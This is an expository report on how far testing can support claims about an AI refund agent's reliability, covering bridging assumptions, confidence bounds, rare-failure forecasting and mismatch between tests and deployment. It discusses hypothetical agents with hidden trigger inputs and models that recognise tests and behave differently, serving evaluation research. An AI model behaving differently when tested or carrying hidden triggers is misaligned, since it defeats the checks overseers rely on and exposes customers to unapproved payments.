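A pollster can learn a good deal about 200 million voters from 1,000 of them because there is reason to think that the 1,000 resemble the rest. Testing only a tiny share of an agent's inputs therefore doesn't by itself rule out conclusions about the others, but testers need a similar reason to draw them. Bougé (1985) points out in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* that finitely many test results can't support a conclusion about infinitely many inputs without a hypothesis that already covers infinitely many. A *bridging assumption* is whatever must be true for results on tested inputs to be evidence about untested ones. It can replace a great deal of testing, since the size of the test set depends on the strength of the hypotheses, as Bernot (1992) observes in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*.

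One candidate is random sampling, in which testers draw requests at random from the population R1 will serve. Any common kind of failure will then probably turn up in the sample. This assumption is about how the testers choose requests, so it holds even if the agent is as perverse as B, and it lets them put a confidence bound on a rate such as the one in Claim 2. It cannot establish Claim 1, because a sample can easily miss a single bad order number. But next month's requests do not exist yet, so the testers have to draw from past requests and assume that future ones will be similar.

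Another candidate is regularity, the assumption that the agent treats similar inputs alike. Bougé discusses a strict version, the uniformity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the domain can be divided into groups, and a program that handles one member of a group correctly handles all of them correctly. One test per group is then enough. A tester who writes only one test for "damaged item, under $50" is relying on this hypothesis, usually without saying so. Claim 3 is a weaker regularity assumption. If rewording a request rarely changes R1's decision, the shop can learn a lot about other wordings by testing one.

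Budd and colleagues rely on a different kind of regularity. Their "competent programmer hypothesis" is that a program written by someone who understands the task is either correct or close to a correct program. When a program passes its tests, they conclude only that it is correct or "pathological". This reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, because no programmer wrote its rules and nobody has defined which models are close to a correct one.

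The third candidate is known structure. Budd and colleagues prove that it can greatly reduce the number of tests needed for programs written as decision tables, in which each rule matches some combination of yes-or-no conditions to a set of actions. With n conditions there are up to 2ⁿ inputs. If exactly one rule applies to every input, and each rule leads to a different set of actions, about 2nm tests can distinguish a table with m rules from every other such table with the same conditions and actions. For 20 conditions and 30 rules, that means about 1,200 tests instead of 1,048,576. The four-answer programs went undetected because several of their rules led to the same action. Chow, in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, similarly makes the problem manageable by testing only control structures with a limited number of states. The shop has this kind of knowledge about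 the structure of its payment tool, but not about the language model inside R1.

Bridging assumptions are easy to overlook when they are part of a calculation. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives a deliberately naive example. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be malicious or harmless, and a malicious one misbehaves on 1% of inputs, independently each time. After 1,000 passed tests, the odds that it is malicious have fallen from even to less than 1 in 20,000. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the 1% rate is the same in tests and in use, which would be false of a model that can recognize tests. Spelda and Stritecky similarly object that reliability figures in general require an assumption about how errors are distributed over all inputs, which the tests alone cannot supply.

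### How far off an estimate can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large the resulting mistake can be. The result applies to a passive evaluator, who draws inputs at random from a test distribution, observes the outputs, and estimates the average loss in deployment. Loss runs from 0 for good behavior to 1 for the worst. The deployment distribution may differ from the test distribution. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its makers rarely tested in snow but sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

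The result compares two models. One is safe on all inputs. The other behaves identically except on a set of "trigger" inputs. The symbols are:

- m, the number of tests
- ε, the probability that a test input is a trigger (at most)
- δ, the probability that a deployment input is a trigger (at least)
- L, the difference between the unsafe model's average loss on triggers and its average loss on other inputs

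Whatever method the evaluator uses, their expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The reasoning takes only a few steps. A test input misses the triggers with probability 1 − ε, so all m tests miss them with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. When that happens, the evaluator sees the same results from both models and has no basis for giving them different estimates. But the true average losses differ by at least δL, so any single estimate is off by at least δL/2 for one of the models. If each model is equally likely, the evaluator has an even chance of facing that one, which turns the half into a quarter. (The quarter is conservative. The errors for the two models always add up to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2, and the bound could be twice as high.)

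Suppose the shop starts selling in Britain after it has approved R1, and a tenth of all requests are now in pounds, so δ = 0.1. In the test distribution only 1 request in 100,000 was in pounds, so ε = 0.00001, and the testers ran m = 10,000 requests. Let L = 1, which means that the faulty agent breaks the policy on every request in pounds and on no others. Then (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905, so nine times out of ten the tests contain no request in pounds at all. The bound is

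(0.1 × 1 / 4) × 0.905 ≈ 0.023

An error of 2.3 percentage points is 23 times the violation rate that Claim 2 allows. The faulty agent would break the policy about 10,000 times a month, even though most evaluators would have seen a perfect score.

The bound is close to zero if the tests come from the deployment distribution. With ε and δ both equal to 0.1, the chance that 10,000 tests all miss the triggers is practically zero. Even for the least favorable value of δ, the bound would be only about 0.00001. So the harm in this example comes from the mismatch between tests and use, and 10,000 tests would have been plenty without it.

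The result assumes that the two models match perfectly outside the trigger set, so no other test gives the evaluator a hint. It also assumes that the evaluator cannot choose inputs, inspect the model or see deployment data. A tester who could choose inputs and thought of Britain could expose the faulty agent with a single order in pounds. Srivastava also assumes, in the evaluator's favor, that the unsafe model's behavior on a trigger is unmistakable.

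### Two internal models behind the same behavior

In Srivastava's example, enough further tests of the same kind would reveal the fault. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a case in which even unlimited observation of an agent in one environment would not be enough to predict its next choice.

They assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of causes and effects, and that it picks the decision this model rates best. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it has correct beliefs about what each decision does in the observed environment. Observers see the decisions and their results but not the internal model. After something in the environment changes, the agent is *weakly predictable* if observers can rule out at least one decision, because every internal model that fits the data rates it below the best.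 It is *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all decisions but one.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which observers cannot tell apart, and blood pressure is at a certain level in two of the types. In the data, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take another drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to that level. Two internal models fit all the earlier data exactly but disagree about these patients:

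| | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, both models | 40% | 60% | 1 |
| Patients on the other drug, model 1 | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| Patients on the other drug, model 2 | 80% | 40% | 0 |

The models can differ because three of the five types never had that blood pressure in the data. Among the two types that did, treatment 1 helped both and treatment 0 helped only one, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of one patient in five, or 0.2. The other three types make up 0.6 of the patients, and in an internal model they might all do better on treatment 1 or all do better on treatment 0. The AI may therefore believe that treatment 1's advantage is anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues state this as two lower bounds, −0.4 for the advantage of treatment 1 over 0 and −0.8 for that of treatment 0 over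 1. Both bounds are negative, so observers can't rule out either treatment, and data on more patients of the old kind would not change the bounds.

Theorem 1 in the paper says exactly when observers can rule something out after a change that fixes a variable at a known value. In the simplest case, with outcomes of 0 or 1 and no further information about the patient, they can exclude decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

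s(d) − [s(d*) + 1 − q] > 0

Here s is the share of observed cases under a decision that had the new value and also turned out well, and q is the share of cases under d* that had the new value. For cases that the data do not cover, the formula assumes the worst outcome for d and the best for d*. If the result is still positive, d is better than d* under every internal model that fits the data. In the example, comparing treatment 1 as d with treatment 0 as d* gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, so treatment 0 is not ruled out. But suppose that 90% of the earlier patients had already had the new blood pressure, with s = 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.3 for treatment 0. The result would be 0.8 − (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4, and observers could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

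So past behavior supports predictions about new conditions if those conditions were already common in the data. Observations from several environments also narrow the bounds, as does knowing which hidden factors can affect both the changed variable and the outcome. Weaker assumptions widen them. If the AI's beliefs about the observed environment may be off by up to 0.1 in probability, the example's bounds fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI is told that something has changed but not how, observers can never rule out any decision.

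Something similar could happen at the shop if its courier stopped reporting delivery dates. In the tests, perhaps only lost parcels had no date, and R1 rightly refunded them. R1 could have been following a rule to refund lost parcels or a rule to refund orders without a date. The shop would find out which when every order lacked a date. The theorem applies to R1 only if R1 pursues a consistent goal with a consistent model of its environment, and the shop would have to assume that too.

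### How much weight the worst cases deserve

A defender of R1 can fairly object that nobody builds agents like B, and Srivastava agrees that the bound concerns worst-case models and does not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle to certifying them arises in adversarial cases rather than typical ones, although random programs are not much like trained models either.

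Experiments on training give the defender some support. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) carried out 45 more training runs on small language models of five sizes, varying the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The runs generally developed very consistently, with a few outliers. Such consistency would be surprising if training were as arbitrary as the choice between A and B.

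But similar training runs can produce models that answer individual questions differently. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports on a language model fine-tuned twice with different seeds. Both versions were right 60% of the time, but only 20% of their predictions matched, the lowest agreement possible for two models with that accuracy. This result supports a forecast of the overall score much better than a claim about any particular request.

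The two-agent argument proves that an assumption is necessary, but it gives no reason to think the assumption is false. Anyone who rejected R1 only because B is conceivable would also have to reject every bridge and every medicine. But whoever approves R1 needs a reason beyond the passed tests to believe that it is not like B, because B would have passed them too. The objection that B is merely conceivable is also much stronger against the agent that misbehaves on one order number than against the one that ignores currencies, because programmers often make the second kind of mistake.

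### How to test a bridging assumption

A bridging assumption is a claim about the world, so the shop can state what would show it to be false. The uniformity hypothesis, for example, is false for a group if R1 handles one member correctly and another incorrectly. Testers should therefore try several requests from each group that differ in ways the group's definition ignores, such as currency, language or the customer's history. They can also hold back an entire group, such as gift-card orders. Someone who has seen R1's results on all the other groups predicts how often it will break the policy on the held-back group, and the testers then run those orders. If such predictions often fail, the shop has little reason to expect good behavior on kinds of request that nobody has thought of.

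If the shop relies on random sampling, it can compare the tested requests with live ones. Any feature that is common in use but rare in the tests could be a trigger, and a count of currencies would have exposed the problem with pounds on the first day of British sales. If the shop relies on known structure, an engineer can read the payment tool's code and look for a way to move money without passing the approval check. If the shop expects a particular change, it can make that change in a test copy first. For example, deleting the delivery dates from 500 ordinary orders would show whether R1 gives refunds because parcels are lost or because dates are missing.

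None of these checks proves an assumption, because they too cover only some cases. R1 may behave consistently in 20 groups and not in the 21st. They do give a false assumption a chance to fail before customers find the exception. The shop can write down an assumption for each claim, together with an observation that would refute it:

| Claim | Bridging assumption | What would refute the assumption |
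|---|---|---|
| 1 (never) | Every payment goes through a tool that checks for approval | A route to the customer's account that bypasses the check |
| 2 (rate) | The tested requests are a random sample of requests like next month's | A kind of request that is common in use and rare in the tests |
| 3 (stability) | Staff reword requests in the ways that customers' wordings really vary | Customers' own wordings changing decisions more often than staff's do |
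| 4 (forecast) | The first month's mix of requests resembles the records behind the estimate | A large shift toward cases that the policy reserves for staff |

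## Work out how much random testing can support

Claim 2 depends on the tested requests being a random sample of requests like next month's. If they are, the shop can calculate how many clean runs it needs to rely on the claim. The same calculation shows that supporting Claim 1 would take more tests than the shop could run.

### Why the draw has to be random

Suppose R1 mishandles requests that mention two orders, and these make up 2% of all requests. Staff who write 3,000 test requests by hand may never think to put two orders in one message, and the engineers who wrote R1's instructions probably didn't think of it either. A random sample of 3,000 past requests would contain about 60 of these requests even if nobody suspected a problem, because random sampling picks each kind of request about as often as customers send it.

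Let p be R1's violation rate on requests drawn at random from the domain. Every draw has the same probability p of producing a violation, wherever R1's failures lie. Nobody knows the probability for a hand-picked list, which is higher than p if the testers are good at finding failures and lower if they overlook the same cases as the engineers. A hand-picked list may well expose more faults, but 3,000 passes on it put no upper limit on p.

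Random sampling has to cover every part of the agent's input. A tester who picks messages at random but runs them all against one tidy test account has sampled only the messages, not the accounts.

### The zero-failure bound

A random request passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent requests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the violation rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set

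(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n random test runs produce no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have found at least one violation more than 95% of the time. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is approximately 3/n.

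Claim 2 requires a bound no higher than 0.001, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 after rounding up. Seven violations in a sample of 2,000 would refute Claim 2, but a sample of that size is too small to support it, because the bound would be 1.5 per 1,000 even with no violations.

A single violation does not sink the claim, but it raises the price. The shop then needs the chance of zero or one violation to be at most 5%:

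(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

With p = 0.001, a test that allows one violation takes about 4,742 runs. The shop has to choose between the two plans before it starts. If it aims for 2,995 clean runs and extends the test to 4,742 only when one violation appears, an agent exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets a second chance.

The zero-failure plan can also reject good agents. An agent that breaks the policy once in 2,000 requests easily satisfies Claim 2, but it would fail the 2,995-run test about 78% of the time. An agent would need a true violation rate of about 1 in 28,000 to have a 90% chance of passing. A larger test that allows a few violations is less likely to reject good agents.

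For rarer events the number of runs grows in proportion:

| Violation rate below | Clean runs, 95% confidence | Clean runs, 99% confidence | The shop's traffic at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3% of a month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 30% of a month |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 3 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 30 months |

Claim 1 would need a row with a bound of zero, and the table has none. After 10,000 clean runs the bound is about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 30 unapproved payments a month. The shop can get a tighter bound by sampling only requests where a violation is possible. If the payment tool cannot refund more than the customer paid, only orders above $200 can lead to a violation. Suppose they account for 5% of requests, or 5,000 a month. Then 2,995 clean runs on a random sample of those orders would give a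 bound of about five violations a month, compared with about 100 if the same number of runs were spread over all requests.

### When the grader misses violations

All this assumes that the grader notices every violation. If it catches only a share s of them, a random run produces a recorded violation with probability sp, and a clean record means less:

(1 − sp)ⁿ = 0.05

With s = 0.8, the shop needs 3,744 clean runs to support Claim 2. With s = 0.5 it needs 5,990.

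The shop can estimate s from the 100 known violations it uses to check the grader. If the grader catches 80 of them, the true share could plausibly be as low as 72%, so a cautious shop would plan for about 4,160 runs. The known violations also have to resemble those R1 would commit. A grader that catches every overpayment but misses every wrongful refusal would score 80% on a set of 80 overpayments and 20 wrongful refusals. If R1's only fault is refusing valid claims, that grader will catch none of its violations, however many runs the shop adds.

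False alarms push the estimate the other way. If the grader wrongly flags a share f of correct decisions, the share of runs it flags is sp + f(1 − p), so

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Suppose it flags 0.28% of runs, with s = 0.8 and f = 0.2%. The formula then gives a violation rate of 0.1%, which is the limit in Claim 2. The rate would be 0.16% if f were 0.15%, and 0.04% if f were 0.25%. Few shops could measure f that precisely, so the correction can't replace the staff review of flagged runs.

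Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) take a stricter view in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, holding that the arithmetic applies to safety software only if testers detect every failure, including those hidden by another fault. At the shop, for example, an outage in the payment system could block a payment that R1 should never have ordered, and a grader that reads only the list of completed payments would record a pass.

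### Where testing runs out

Aircraft engineers met this problem long before anyone built language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat a program as a black box that fails on each input with a constant probability p. If it receives K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

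If a system must have at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a 10-hour mission, one that just meets this requirement runs for about 10¹⁰ hours, on average, before it fails. Testers with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years. They would need about 3 × 10¹⁰ hours of testing without a failure to have 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

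Engineers hoped to shorten testing with *reliability growth models*. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and continue, and the model projects how reliability will improve with further fixes. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the mission requirement allows a failure probability of only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the failure probabilities reaches that level after 23 fixes. But by then the remaining bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, the required testing time ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if the trend holds.

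*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it removes less risk. The paper cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of use.

Claim 2 is much easier for the shop to test, because it needs thousands of runs rather than trillions. But suppose the managers want 95% confidence that R1 has at least a 99% chance of getting through a year, or 1.2 million requests, without an unapproved payment. The violation rate would have to be below about 8 in a billion, and to show that, the shop would need about 358 million runs without a violation, which is nearly 300 years of its traffic.

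If a second model reviews R1's payments, the two error rates can be multiplied only if the reviewer is no more likely to err on requests that R1 gets wrong than on others. In that case, if R1 errs once in 1,000 requests and the reviewer misses one error in 1,000, both fail on one request in a million. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Two language models trained on similar text may well share weaknesses too. To measure how often both fail together, the shop would have to test the combination, which takes as many runs as testing any other system with that failure rate.

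### What prior evidence adds

The 95% describes the testing method. It is not the probability that Claim 2 is true, which depends also on what the shop had reason to believe before the test. Bayesian statistics makes that dependence explicit. One starts with a *prior*, a distribution of belief over the possible values of p, and updates it on the results. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally credible at the start, then after n clean runs the chance that the next m are also clean is

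(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is about one half. Littlewood reports an equivalent result, which he and Lorenzo Strigini published in 1993, that a system that has run for t hours without failure has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another t hours. By the same formula, 10,000 clean runs give R1 about a 9% chance of a clean month of 100,000 requests.

That prior is pessimistic, since nobody who has used R1 thinks a violation rate of 90% is as likely as one of 0.1%. A better prior can replace some test runs, but someone has to justify it. Suppose the shop wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million and can do 3,000 runs. With the simplest family of priors, it would need a prior equivalent to about 2,992,700 clean runs. That prior alone gives 94.98% confidence, and 3,000 clean runs raise it to 95%, so the approval would depend almost entirely on the justification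 for the prior.

Sometimes the prior concerns whether a violation is possible at all. Tests then help most with faults that would show often. Say the shop is 90% sure that the payment tool blocks every unapproved payment, and thinks a faulty block would let through one request in 100,000. Then 10,000 clean runs raise its confidence only to about 91%, because a faulty block would probably have passed as well. If a faulty block would let through one request in 100, the same clean record would make the shop practically certain that the block works.

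Littlewood describes how this worked for the protection software at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Assessors had evidence from the development process, an analysis of the code and extensive tests, but the tests were not a statistically representative sample of real demands, so nobody could calculate a failure rate directly from them. The experts settled on one in 1,000, which turned out to be enough after engineers re-examined the safety of the whole plant. Littlewood admits that such judgments are informal, and that experts find it hard to tell how far one kind of evidence repeats another.

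### How much behavior the tests have not shown

The zero-failure bound covers only violations the grader can recognize. Testers may also want to know how often R1 will do something they have never seen it do, good or bad. The *Good-Turing estimate* approximates this rate from a count of rare observations. Statisticians use it to judge how many animals belong to species that nobody has caught.

Suppose testers run 20 random requests and sort the runs by what R1 did:

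| Kind of behavior | Runs |
|---|---|
| Pays | 11 |
| Refuses | 5 |
| Passes the request to staff | 2 |
| Asks for a photo, then pays | 1 |
| Pays, then cancels the payment | 1 |

Two kinds of behavior appeared exactly once in the 20 runs. Dividing the number of such kinds by the number of runs gives an estimated probability of 2/20, or 10%, that the next run will show a new kind. This works because if any one of the 20 runs had come last, it would have shown a new kind only if no other run showed the same behavior, and that is true of two of the runs.

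If 12 kinds of behavior appeared only once in 3,000 runs, an estimated 0.4% of requests, or about 400 a month, would lead to behavior that no test had shown. Most of that behavior may be harmless, but the shop cannot know this without having seen it.

Böhme applied this idea to software in *STADS* (2018), where the "species" can be paths through a program's code and the inputs come from a fuzzer, a tool that generates them automatically. If the species are defined finely enough to tell vulnerabilities apart, a run that reveals a new kind of vulnerability also reveals a new species, so the chance of a new species is an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of vulnerability. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that a security assessor could use the estimate to measure the remaining risk, and that certifiers could set thresholds for it, provided the attacker has no more resources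 and no better fuzzer than the assessor. The estimate does not cover a customer who rewords his request until R1 pays, because he is not choosing inputs at random.

The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort the runs. It would be close to 100% if they treated every different wording of a reply as a new kind, because nearly all 3,000 runs would be unique, and zero if they sorted only into "pays" and "does not pay". The shop should choose the categories before it looks at the runs, and two runs in the same category should matter to it in the same way.

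### Why 3,000 runs may count for fewer

The formulas assume that each run is a fresh, independent draw, which is easy to violate when testing agents. A team may take 300 requests, run each ten times and report 3,000 runs. If R1 either always or never breaks the policy on a given request, the repeats add no information. The shop then has only 300 observations, and its bound is 1% rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent runs would give.

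Repeating a test adds information, because the same request can go well many times and then badly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave the single answer it rated most likely, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

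Statisticians describe the overlap between repeats by a correlation ρ, which is 0 if repeats are as good as new requests and 1 if they are worthless. With k runs of each request, the total number of runs is worth roughly

total runs / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ten runs per request and ρ = 0.5, 3,000 runs give about as much information as 545 independent runs. To estimate an overall rate such as the one in Claim 2, the shop should use a new request for every run if it has enough requests. Repeated runs are useful for finding out how risky a particular request is.

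Memory creates another kind of dependence. If R1 stores a note after one request and reads it during the next, an early mistake may cause later ones. Ladkin and Littlewood require that nothing carries over from one run to the next, but if the program regularly returns to a known starting state, they allow testers to treat everything between two resets as one long input. If R1 keeps a separate memory for each customer, each input is a customer's whole history. If all customers share one memory that the shop clears every night, each input is a full day, and a month of testing supplies only 30 of them.

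Failures also cluster in time. Suppose the courier's tracking system is down on one day in 100, and R1 mishandles 20% of requests on those days but follows the policy on all others. Its long-run violation rate is 0.2%, twice the limit in Claim 2. Yet about 74% of 30-day months have no outage, and a sample of any size from one of those months would contain no violations. Drawing requests from a whole year would help if the testers also reproduced the outages.

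Some shared conditions are harder to notice. Ladkin and Littlewood tell of a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. All the runs the developer had logged took place with GPS available, so no number of such runs could show what would happen without it.

The arithmetic still holds when R1 makes random choices, as long as it makes them afresh on every run. A guarantee can also allow dependence within one request. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, estimate how many times one can run a prompt before the first unsafe answer. They train a model to predict this number, then check its predictions on separate prompts and lower them until they are too high for only a chosen share of prompts, such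 as 10%. Their guarantee allows any dependence between repeated answers to one prompt, for example when a user keeps adjusting an attack, but it requires prompts drawn independently from the same population as future ones.

### When a change restarts the count

Suppose R1 breaks the policy on run 2,500, and an engineer adds a sentence to its instructions to prevent a repeat. The shop cannot count the earlier passes and run only 495 more. Littlewood points out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, however good its earlier record. He recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free runs since the last change.

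Earlier test results may not hold after even a one-sentence change to R1's instructions, because the new sentence becomes part of the input to every decision. In ordinary code, an engineer can sometimes show that a fix affects only one function, and so has some reason to trust earlier results for the rest. Small changes of wording can greatly change a language model's behavior. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions in 25 ways without trying to trick the target. With the most effective rewording of one question, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. That is a worst case, and it concerns a question rather than instructions, but it is a reason not to assume that small edits have small effects.

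The new count also needs new requests. The engineer wrote the fix around the request that failed, so rerunning the old sample would overstate the new version's reliability. The shop can still use the old sample to compare the two versions request by request and quickly find out whether the fix has broken something else. If the model's vendor releases an update every month, the shop needs 2,995 clean runs every month to keep Claim 2 supported.

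### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the sample

A test of n random queries with no failures can't show whether failures rarer than about 3/n will happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn about these rarer failures by using each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model shows a certain behavior when it answers that query, rather than only whether the query passed. Two queries may both pass an ordinary test even though one would fail once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in 100,000.

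The most dangerous query among 100,000 is likely to be worse than the most dangerous among 1,000, and Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier query. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large and small values, suggests that the top of many distributions resembles the top of a Gumbel distribution. In that case

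ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

In terms of probabilities, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Take a test of 1,000 queries in which the tenth-riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 and the riskiest has 1 in 1,000. Going from the tenth place to the first is a tenfold step in rarity, and −ln p falls from 11.5 to 6.9, a factor of 0.6. If the line continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have −ln p of about 4.1, which is a probability of 1.6%. The riskiest of 100,000 will have a probability of about 8%. (This draws the line through two points for simplicity, while the real method fits all ten.)

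The method was tested on 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, using 100,000 queries per subject, all intended to extract harmful information. Forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries were compared with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

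The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence because that takes little computation, although a model can reveal the same information in many other ways. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

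Sampling whole answers takes many samples when failures are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct the estimate for the alteration. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the real model and 1 in 10 in the altered one, 500 samples from the altered model will contain about 50 harmful answers. Counting each as a thousandth of a harmful answer gives 0.05 in 500 samples, or 1 in 10,000. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a shop that rents its model from a vendor would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also proposes using more precise probability estimates in the forecasts of Jones and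 colleagues.

Better measurements do not help if the line is wrong. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which fails if customers change their habits or adapt their attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found large errors even when that assumption held. They took prompts labeled "toxic" that real users had sent to chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. They split the prompts at random into test and deployment sets, but the forecast still underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried.

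They trace the error to three causes. Ten scores are few enough for chance to distort the line, the true tail may bend away from it, and the small set may happen to lack a rare kind of input. In a navigation game they built, about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. A test set of 96 layouts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 1,920 contained about three, and the line fitted to ordinary layouts could not account for them. The original experiments may have gone better because their inputs included fewer rare kinds. Jones and colleagues produced the queries on each subject from a single set of instructions, so those queries were probably more alike than the messages real people send. Angell and colleagues also report accurate worst-case forecasts, but they divided 25 rewordings of each question at random between the two sets, so nearly every question in one set had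 reworded versions in the other.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until its failures follow the line. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training needs a safeguard because a model can also become easier to forecast by getting worse. Without the safeguard, the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

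The shop could try such a forecast for Claim 1 by running 1,000 random requests 100 times each in a copy of the payment system. If fewer than ten requests lead to an unapproved payment, the shop has too few points to fit the line and needs more runs or a finer measure of how close R1 came to making one. If the line predicts an unapproved payment within the first 100,000 requests, the managers have good reason to hold R1 back. They should give much less weight to a reassuring forecast, because the 1,000 requests may not include the kind that R1 handles worst.

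## Check that the tests resemble deployment

If 2,995 randomly drawn test requests produce no violations, that result supports Claim 2 only for requests like those in the draw. R1's next 100,000 requests will come from other customers and pass through live systems, and R1 may be able to detect that it isn't being tested. The shop therefore has to find out how its tests differ from deployment and whether R1 behaves differently as a result.

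### How tests and deployment come apart

Testing an agent takes thousands of conversations, so a second language model often plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 of these simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks, using the same agent and automatic grader throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Simulated customers tend to give all their details at once and to stay polite when the agent makes a mistake. Only 1% of the messages from one simulator, GPT-4o, were short, compared with 29% of the messages from people. The people in the study were also playing a role, so real customers with their own money at stake may behave differently from them too.

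Results also depend on who takes part. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 retail tasks to participants in four countries. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Tests with simulated customers predicted both groups' results poorly, with an average error of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, replacing the Claude model that played the customer with a newer one raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

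A test database usually doesn't change during a test, but live systems change while the agent works. A parcel may arrive between R1's third step and its fifth, or the courier's server may stop responding. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) remark in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. Tests in which every tool works will not reveal this misbehavior.

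Tests also tend to start with an empty memory. Suppose R1 breaks the policy once in 2,000 requests when it has no notes on a customer, and once in 20 when its memory contains a note about an exception that staff granted. If 2% of live requests come with such a note, the overall rate is about 1.5 per 1,000. That is too high for Claim 2, but tests with empty memories would show only 0.5 per 1,000.

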